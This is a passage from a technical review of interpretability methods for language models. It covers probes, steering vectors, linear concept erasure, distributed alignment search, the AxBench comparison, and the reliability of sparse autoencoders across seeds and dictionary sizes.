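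They tested both methods on LLaMA-2 with simple factual statements. They found a direction from statements about which country a city is in, then added it to or subtracted it from the vectors at the end of statements about Spanish words, and asked the model whether each statement was true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it judges true ones, or the reverse.

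| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

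The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the large gap between their steering effects in the 13B model. In the 70B model the gap is much smaller, and logistic regression is slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false. The mean difference looks like the safer default for steering, but its advantage varies with the model.

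### What to compare a direction with

A probe with thousands of weights can find a pattern in almost any small set of examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) fitted linear classifiers to 1,000 vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat, half from answers that showed a behaviour and half from answers that didn't. The two halves were separate along the classifiers' directions, even for behaviours where they overlapped heavily along the mean difference. This separation is weak evidence that the classifiers found the behaviours, because in a space with 4,096 coordinates a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of 500 points.

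One way to check a probe is to shuffle the labels, train it again and compare the two versions on examples neither has seen. The version trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If the examples are words in context, a stricter check is to give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that also does well when trained on these labels is probably memorising words.

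Random labels don't help when the real labels correlate with something else. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85, so a "truth" probe could be measuring plausibility. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. Probes therefore need testing on datasets built differently from their training data. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text whose last token was either the likeliest continuation or only the 100th likeliest. Those probes did well on datasets where plausible statements tend to be true, and worse than chance where they tend to be false. By contrast, probes trained on number comparisons in both directions ("larger than"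 and "smaller than") scored above 95% on statements about Spanish words in the two larger models.

Whether a direction generalises to other kinds of statement can depend on the size of the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separate along a common direction. Someone who had only the "larger than" data for the 13B model could easily have thought they had found a direction for truth when it represented something narrower, perhaps related to the order of the numbers.

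Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the output. The usual control is a random direction of equal length. In a swap, however, this barely edits the vector, because two reviews differ along a random direction by only about 1/√*d* of their total distance, or around 2% in Pythia-1.4B. The near-zero scores in the sentiment table would therefore be expected even if the model were sensitive to changes in every direction. Adding a random vector as long as the real edit is a fairer test.

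An even harder test is to compare a direction with one for a related property. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 for making the model treat false Spanish statements as true and 0.54 for the reverse. The truth direction from the cities dataset scored 0.77 and 0.90. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in those Spanish statements, so part of the apparent effect of truth may come from plausibility. Marks and Tegmark don't fully explain why this baseline does so well.

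### Erasing a property

If a model relies on a property, removing that property should make the model perform worse. Tigges and colleagues removed the value along their sentiment direction, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on real reviews. Removing the value only at commas accounted for 36 of those 76 percentage points, so the model apparently gathers information about sentiment at punctuation as well as at emotive words.

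Removing one direction may leave the property readable along another. In the example with true and false statements, after projecting out the classifier's direction, the two groups' averages still differ by (0.9, 1.0), and a new classifier would be right 69% of the time. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, addresses this by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds on part-of-speech labels in BERT removed 360 dimensions, but a probe still did better than always guessing the most common label.

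*LEACE* proves that one round is enough if it removes the right thing. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss, such as that of logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Among all linear edits (plus a constant) that make the averages equal, the method picks the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two classes its formula reduces to

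$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

where μ is the overall mean. The edit reads the property along the classifier's direction *w* and removes it along the mean difference δ, so it uses each direction for what it does best. In the example, the point (1.9, 1) becomes (0.9, 1). The average squared change is 1.19, compared with 2 for simply setting the first coordinate to zero. When the vectors have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the two directions coincide. In that case, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves, subtracting a vector's component along the steering direction is already the best erasure.

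*LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the input to every block of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, and that of Pythia-12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Removing random subspaces of the same size gave losses of 0.69 and 0.63. Grammar clearly matters to these models, but the edit probably damaged other information as well. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's data, and a model that loses only part-of-speech information shouldn't do worse than that.

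The layer where erasing a property does the most harm can also differ from the layer where a probe predicts that property best. In BERT, erasing part of speech at a single layer did the most harm at layer 11, although linear probes predicted it most accurately at earlier layers.

Equal class averages prevent only linear classifiers from detecting a property. An MLP block can still distinguish −3 and 3 from 0, as in the earlier ReLU example, so a model may be able to use the property even after linear erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased vectors with nonlinear predictors.

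### Learning which subspace to swap

Probes and averages find a direction first and test its effect afterwards. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction directly on its effect. DAS requires a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows, including the intermediate values the algorithm computes.

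1. Choose a base input, a source input and one intermediate value. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if that value came from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate their vectors at some layer with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Replace the first few rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the output matches the algorithm's more often.

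The share of matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score as meaning that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for the rotation with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if the two resulting coordinates add up to more than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the network stores *p* and *q* separately, its output should switch to "true" when *p* comes from the source. Replacing the base's first rotated coordinate with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". If one undoes the rotation before the swap and restores it afterwards, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". The network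 therefore stores *p* and *q* separately, along directions rotated 20 degrees from its coordinate axes.

In a larger test, a network had to decide whether "*w* equals *x*" and "*y* equals *z*" were both true or both false. DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that had to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But closer analysis showed that this subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, so the label "implication" was wrong even though the swap worked.

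DAS requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number as well, by training a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. Swapping more dimensions can work less well. For sentiment, a swap along one direction flipped 53.5% of real reviews, while swaps along two and three flipped 49.0% and 39.4%. All three did almost equally well on the invented reviews, so the larger subspaces probably fitted peculiarities of the training sentences.

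### The dispute over subspace swaps

Because DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns *x* through the third unit. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input.

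The next swap is along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. Their vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The output changes as it would if this direction carried *x*, but the change comes through the second unit, a dormant pathway that no real input activates. The swap activates it because the two inputs differ in the first unit, which the output ignores.

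Makelov and colleagues propose splitting a direction into the part that affects the next computation and the part that does not, then repeating the swap with the first part alone. In this network the first part is (0, 1, 0), and both inputs have the value 0 along it, so the swap no longer has an effect. With a genuine direction, the swap should keep most of its effect.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also reports the problem in a real model, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. Swapping along one direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire output raised it by 8%. A part having more effect than the whole is a warning sign, but this comparison can miss false directions. In the three-unit network, swapping all three units also gives 5, because the third unit does carry *x*. The same could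 happen with a false direction in the residual stream, where many blocks store information side by side. Checking that the edited vector has a normal size doesn't help either, because a swap along a direction never moves the vector further than a full swap would.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Their reply is reasonable, at least for distributed features, because each block reads only some directions, and a direction that represents a feature will often have a component that a given block doesn't read. Such a component can't by itself disqualify the direction. It matters more whether the vectors after the swap resemble vectors that the model produces on real inputs. If they don't, the experiment shows what the network can do but is poor evidence of how it normally works.

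Another objection is that, as Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed, a map between network and algorithm can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network if it may be any nonlinear function. Suppose a layer only stores *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. A flexible enough map can compare *w* with *x* itself, swap the result, and return the stored vector of some input that has the desired combination. The network then behaves as the algorithm predicts, although the layer never compared *w* with *x*. A rotation can't do this, because it only forms weighted sums. DAS results are therefore informative because the map is restricted to rotations, but this restriction assumes that the network keeps its intermediate values in linear subspaces.

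### AxBench

Most of these studies examine one or two properties in detail, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain it, and another 72 ordinary responses were the negative examples.

The detection test measures how well a method recognises the concept in new text. It includes hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, the model follows everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. A fluent response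 that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0. For each concept, half of the instructions are used to pick the best steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
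| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The probe works as well as the mean difference for reading but less than half as well for steering. The weaker steering matches the example with the correlated coordinates, but that example would also predict that the probe reads better than the mean difference. Perhaps the hard negatives, which are absent from the training data, cancel that advantage.

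The detection scores are less informative than they look, because counting words, without using any model vectors, scores 0.914. GPT-4o-mini evidently used telltale words when it wrote about a concept, so a method can score highly just by spotting them.

The steering scores are less encouraging, because asking the model to bring in the concept works better than any direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, comes closest. It trains a single direction for both detection and steering, and pushes harder where it detects the concept more strongly. On the 2B model it nearly matches prompting at the earlier layer (0.633 against 0.698), but on the 9B model it falls far behind. For all methods, a stronger push made the model worse at following the instruction.

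*Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to the low score for sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels. It uses AxBench's ratings with concepts from Stack Exchange forums and claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Wu and colleagues had themselves attributed part of the low score to poor automatic labels for the autoencoders' directions.

### Why steering fails on some prompts

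Steering with a difference of means can work on average but fail on many individual questions. Braun used this method to steer Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours. One was a preference for immediate rewards, tested with questions such as whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun appended the impatient answer to one copy of each question and the patient answer to another, took the difference between the two copies' vectors at layer 13, and averaged over 250 questions. On new questions, steering made the desired answer more likely on average. But it made that answer less likely on about a third of the new questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

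Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. The first was how well the 250 individual differences agreed with their average. Suppose three questions give the differences (3, 0), (3, 0) and (−1, 2). Their average, (1.67, 0.67), has a negative dot product with (−1, 2), so adding it moves the third question slightly the wrong way. The second measurement was how clearly the two kinds of answer separated along the steering vector. They formed two distinct clusters for the easiest behaviours but largely overlapped for the hardest.

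Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction that works for every prompt, so a fixed vector approximates them badly. The correlations fit this explanation, though they come from one layer of one fairly old model. They are still useful in practice because one can check both measurements before steering.

Better training examples did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of writing the prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples of the behaviour. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour pointed in quite different directions (average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86), but they performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Adding instructions or worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable. Close agreement therefore seems to be a sign that a behaviour is easy to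 steer rather than a cause of it.

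## Finding directions without labels

Probes, averages and DAS can only find properties that a researcher has already thought of. To find others, researchers collect many vectors and look for a set of directions that describes them better than other sets do, though for some data no such set exists.

### What can single out a set of axes

Suppose a model stores two independent features along perpendicular directions, and the strength of each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If we plot many points, they form a round disc that is dense in the middle. The disc looks the same however we turn it, because its density depends only on the distance from the centre:

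$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$$

No amount of data can therefore reveal the two directions. Means and covariances can't identify them even when the distribution isn't normal. The covariance matrix of uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 is the identity matrix *I*, and a rotation *Q* leaves it unchanged, since *QᵀIQ* = *I*. Identifying the directions requires some other property of the features.

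Principal component analysis (PCA), which SliceGPT uses to choose its rotations, relies on unequal variances. If one feature has variance 4 and the other has variance 1, the disc becomes an ellipse whose long axis is the direction of the first feature. When two variances are nearly equal, small changes in the data can rotate the components a lot. The components are always perpendicular, so PCA can't recover feature directions that aren't, as in superposition.

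Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on features not being normally distributed. Suppose two independent features are each absent 90% of the time. Then 81% of the points are at the origin, 18% lie along one of the two feature directions, and only 1% lie elsewhere, so the plot looks like a cross. If each feature, when present, is equally likely to have a strength of +3.16 or −3.16, its variance is 1, and the cross has the same covariance matrix as a disc of normally distributed points with variance 1 in every direction. But the kurtosis of the cross is 10 along its arms and 6.5 halfway between them, while the kurtosis of the disc is 3 in every direction.

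ICA uses this difference. It first whitens the data, so that the variance is 1 in every direction, and then looks for the rotation that makes the values along each axis as far from normally distributed as possible. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the least normal axes are the least mixed ones.

ICA returns at most as many directions as there are coordinates. Sparse coding can return more if few features are active at once. Suppose three features point to the corners of a triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and only one is active at a time. The data points then lie on three rays, and all three directions are visible in a two-dimensional plot. If all three features were always active with varying strengths, the data points would fill the plane and the three directions would no longer be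 visible.

### Independent components of word vectors

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to word vectors with 300 coordinates. Many of the new axes had a clear theme, and a few axes were enough to describe a word. "Ferrari", for example, had large values on an axis for cars and one for Italian things, and "Kurosawa" on axes for film and Japan. To measure how clear the themes were, the researchers scored how much an unrelated word stood out from the top five words on an axis. ICA's axes scored 1.57 and PCA's 1.13, although both methods start from the same vectors and whiten them in the same way.

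They then ran ICA separately on vectors for seven languages and paired the axes whose values correlated best across translated words. The paired axes often shared a theme, such as first names, ships, plants or meals. They found similar matches when comparing word vectors with BERT and with five image models. PCA's axes matched much less well.

A translation test better shows how much recurs. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched axes to translate English words into five other languages, and were right 19.5% of the time with ICA and 0.9% with PCA. A rotation fitted to known translation pairs was right 85% of the time, so ICA missed most of what the languages share. When the researchers randomly rotated and stretched each language's vectors, ICA still scored 18.6%, while the fitted rotation fell to 18.7%. We should expect this robustness from ICA, because whitening undoes the stretching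 and the search for a rotation undoes the rest. Some axes clearly recur across languages, but the study didn't test whether any model uses them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does sparse coding with a small neural network, which makes it fast enough for billions of vectors. Researchers train it on vectors *h* from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. For each vector, the SAE goes through three steps:

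1. The encoder computes one score for every entry in the dictionary, by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates and adding a bias.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The original rule is ReLU, which removes negative scores. TopK keeps only the *k* largest scores. BatchTopK does the same for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU keeps the scores above a threshold that it learns for each entry.
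3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that entry's direction and adds up the results.

In symbols, with σ for the sparsity rule,

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. The ReLU version also needs a penalty on the scores, because ReLU alone would leave too many entries active:

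$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i$$

Developers keep every direction at length one. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions.

The three directions of the triangle can serve as both the encoder weights and the dictionary. The vector (−1, 1.73) then gets the scores −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original vector up to rounding. With α = 0.4, the penalty shrinks the output slightly, because the loss is lowest when the score is 1.8 instead of 2. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it needs no penalty.

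This procedure doesn't depend on the stored axes. If we rotate all the vectors, we can rotate the encoder weights, the dictionary and the decoder's offset with them. The scores stay the same and so does the length of the error, so the rotated SAE is exactly as good as the original. The sparsity rule does act on each number separately, but those numbers are the scores of the dictionary entries, not the coordinates of the stream. (Researchers usually train SAEs with a version of Adam, which could still favour some axes slightly.)

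The researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 entries per coordinate, a standard choice. For Gemma-2-2B this gave 73,728 entries, with 80 to 320 active at a typical token. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU.

To label an entry, Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts on which the entry was most active and asked for a short description. They then gave the description to a second instance of GPT-4o-mini, which predicted which of 100 texts activated the entry. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

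To test whether the model uses an entry, researchers change its score and put the decoded vector back into the model. In the RAVEL benchmark, they copy selected scores from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

### From small models to large ones

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces sparse coding to a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field, who used it to explain why cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to particular visual patterns.

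In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a paper by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to small transformers. Korznikov and colleagues credit this early work with finding entries for DNA sequences and legal terms, among others. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several open models.

Much of the later work changed the sparsity rule. Korznikov and colleagues describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art on SAEBench, a 2025 set of standard tests. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active entries. These designs reconstruct vectors better than the original ReLU version, but researchers disagree about what can be concluded from good reconstruction.

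### Random baselines

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and in others they kept the trained embedding and unembedding. A language model labelled 100 entries from each SAE and was then scored on how well it recognised the tokens that activate them. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

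A random network can't have learned any concepts, but its vectors still depend on the input, and text is sparse because any given word is absent from most positions. An SAE can therefore recover an easily described entry for a single word from these vectors. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate an entry and found signs of this. The variety grew from layer to layer in the trained models, while entries from the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude that labelling scores don't measure how abstract an entry is, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

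Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They compared normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three baselines. The first had fixed random dictionary directions, and the second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, the dictionary directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

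The third baseline came close to the normal SAE on every test. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal SAE, and scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90. On RAVEL it scored 0.78, while the normal SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. But this baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn quite a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far more than chance would give in a space with 2,304 coordinates.

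The baselines with fixed random parts are a cleaner test. They did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on RAVEL. But fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the normal SAE, at recognising a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from a single entry. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so this last test can't show that the dictionary is right.

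Researchers can check the dictionary directly on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

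This test was hard because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference in a single dot product is about √20/√100 ≈ 0.45, nearly half the strength of a typical feature. In the realistic version, the most common 7–9% of features account for between half and three-fifths of all activations, so the percentages overstate how much the SAEs missed. The result still shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions.

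SAEs have also done poorly on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite negative results that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, as well as AxBench, where SAEs scored well below the difference of means for both detection and steering. These tests favour methods with labels, because someone names the concept in advance and supplies examples, whereas the SAE must already have a suitable entry. They can't measure how well SAEs find properties that nobody listed. But they give a developer who wants to detect a known property a good reason to start with a simpler method.

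### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary, several specific entries often replace a general entry from the smaller one, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem called absorption, the general entry remains but is inactive in some cases it should cover. For example, an entry for words that start with L might be active for most such words but not for "lion", which has its own entry.

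The sparsity penalty can cause both. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions *f*₁ and *f*₂ of length one, and the vector for "lion" is *f*₁ + *f*₂. A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs "lion" using two active entries with a score of 1 each, so the penalty is proportional to 2. If the second entry has the direction (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 instead, it alone can reconstruct "lion" with a score of about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the "starts with L" entry is now inactive for "lion", and the "lion" entry mixes two features.

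*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a general version of this. If a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one, the SAE can gradually shift the general feature into the specific feature's entry without any reconstruction error, and each step lowers the sparsity loss. Absorption therefore results directly from the training objective, and optimising the same objective better won't remove it.

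### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs found the model's true features, two training runs should give the same dictionary in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

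Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for an MLP block in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 entries each, shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia block, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in no other. Some of these had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single dictionary can miss features people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the space, not a list of the features the model uses.

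They also warn that starting SAEs from the same weights can make them falsely appear to agree. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, started all of them from the same random weights, which probably explains why other researchers could match dictionary entries between layers so well. Korznikov and colleagues observed that dictionary directions stay near their starting points while the loss levels off.

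In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on the residual stream of GPT-2 to see which entries reappear across runs. They counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an entry with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller, they came from a different part of the model, and entries had to match only in decoder direction. The paper calls entries "stable" if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" if they reappeared in at most 5%.

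| Sparsity rule | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The old ReLU rule is the most stable, but it explains the least variance. Stable entries also aren't necessarily correct, since a method could return the same mixture of features every time. TopK, which came closest to the true features in the synthetic tests, is among the least stable here.

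The unstable entries have less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, and still found that removing the unstable ones had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of unstable entries, compared with 11.3% of stable ones, so many unstable entries seem to track fragments of spelling. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

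Stability across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which labelling scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few dictionary entries reappeared across seeds, even though many had good descriptions.

They attribute the unstable entries to the same kind of ambiguity as in the disc. If many features share a few dimensions, an SAE can describe those dimensions with many different sets of directions, and the random seed determines which set it learns. In a synthetic test with 32 coordinates, they gave 80 features their own directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

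In GPT-2, the unstable entries of one SAE span nearly the same subspace as those of another, which fits this explanation. But the effective dimension of that subspace is about 60% of the stream's 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The evidence therefore supports a shared region in a loose sense better than it supports a few crowded dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable entries.

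### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model can have one true set of features even if SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most *K* "atoms" out of a total of *M*, each with a non-negative strength:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

They also assume that the directions *aᵢ* are different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the sum, and that all combinations of *K* atoms occur with many different strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that the atoms are unique in a strong sense: no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than *K* active entries, and a dictionary with fewer than *M* entries must sometimes use at least 2*K* active entries.

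Their example is a person who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save space in that person's vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need to combine "sidewalktree" with a word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" therefore soon become more efficient.

Real SAEs have too few entries for all the atoms and see only some kinds of text. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. If *pᵢ* is the share of texts in which atom *i* is active, and the atoms are numbered from most to least common, a good enough dictionary of *m* entries recovers every atom for which

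$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where *C* is a constant. An atom must therefore be common compared with all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary taken together. If the frequencies fall off as 1/*i*², the sum is about 1/*m*, and the guarantee covers roughly the √*m* most common atoms. Up to a constant factor, that is 100 atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 entries and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million.

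This guarantee is weak, though SAEs recovered far more in simulations. It also helps reconcile the theory with the results on seeds. As the dictionary grows, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered rises but their share of the entries falls, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. The theory also suggests that SAEs find common features first, as they did in the synthetic tests of Korznikov and colleagues.

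Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two models that each turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on vectors for 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7.

- Many entries of a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. For SAEs with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries.
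- SAEs trained on different texts should share entries. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five collections of text, compared with at most 15% for PCA, where the median was 1%.
- Large SAEs should recover both general features and the specific ones they include. In tests with word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

The first result is the most impressive, because it goes against the common view that larger dictionaries replace general entries with specific ones. The comparison with PCA is less informative, because PCA's components can rotate a lot when their variances are similar. We would therefore expect few matches even if the texts had the same underlying features.

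The third prediction implies that a general entry lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. The table shows an example for words that start with "a". For each two-letter prefix, it gives the share of words that activated the general "a" entry.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
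| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", entries that mix several atoms. The smallest dictionary has room for one entry that covers the whole family. The medium one has entries that each combine "a" with a specific prefix, as in the "lion" example. The largest has separate entries for "a" and for each prefix.

However, the general entry may come back because the larger SAEs allow more active entries, not because of their size. The SAEs with 65,536 and 131,072 entries had 128 active entries per text, while the smaller ones had 32 or 64. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. This suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active entries, which makes this example weaker evidence for the prediction about size.

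The theory also excludes the case that Gerasimov and colleagues use to explain unstable entries. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so 20 features in one plane violate the assumption that their strengths are recoverable. If a language model has many such groups, the uniqueness proof doesn't apply to them, however large the dictionary is.

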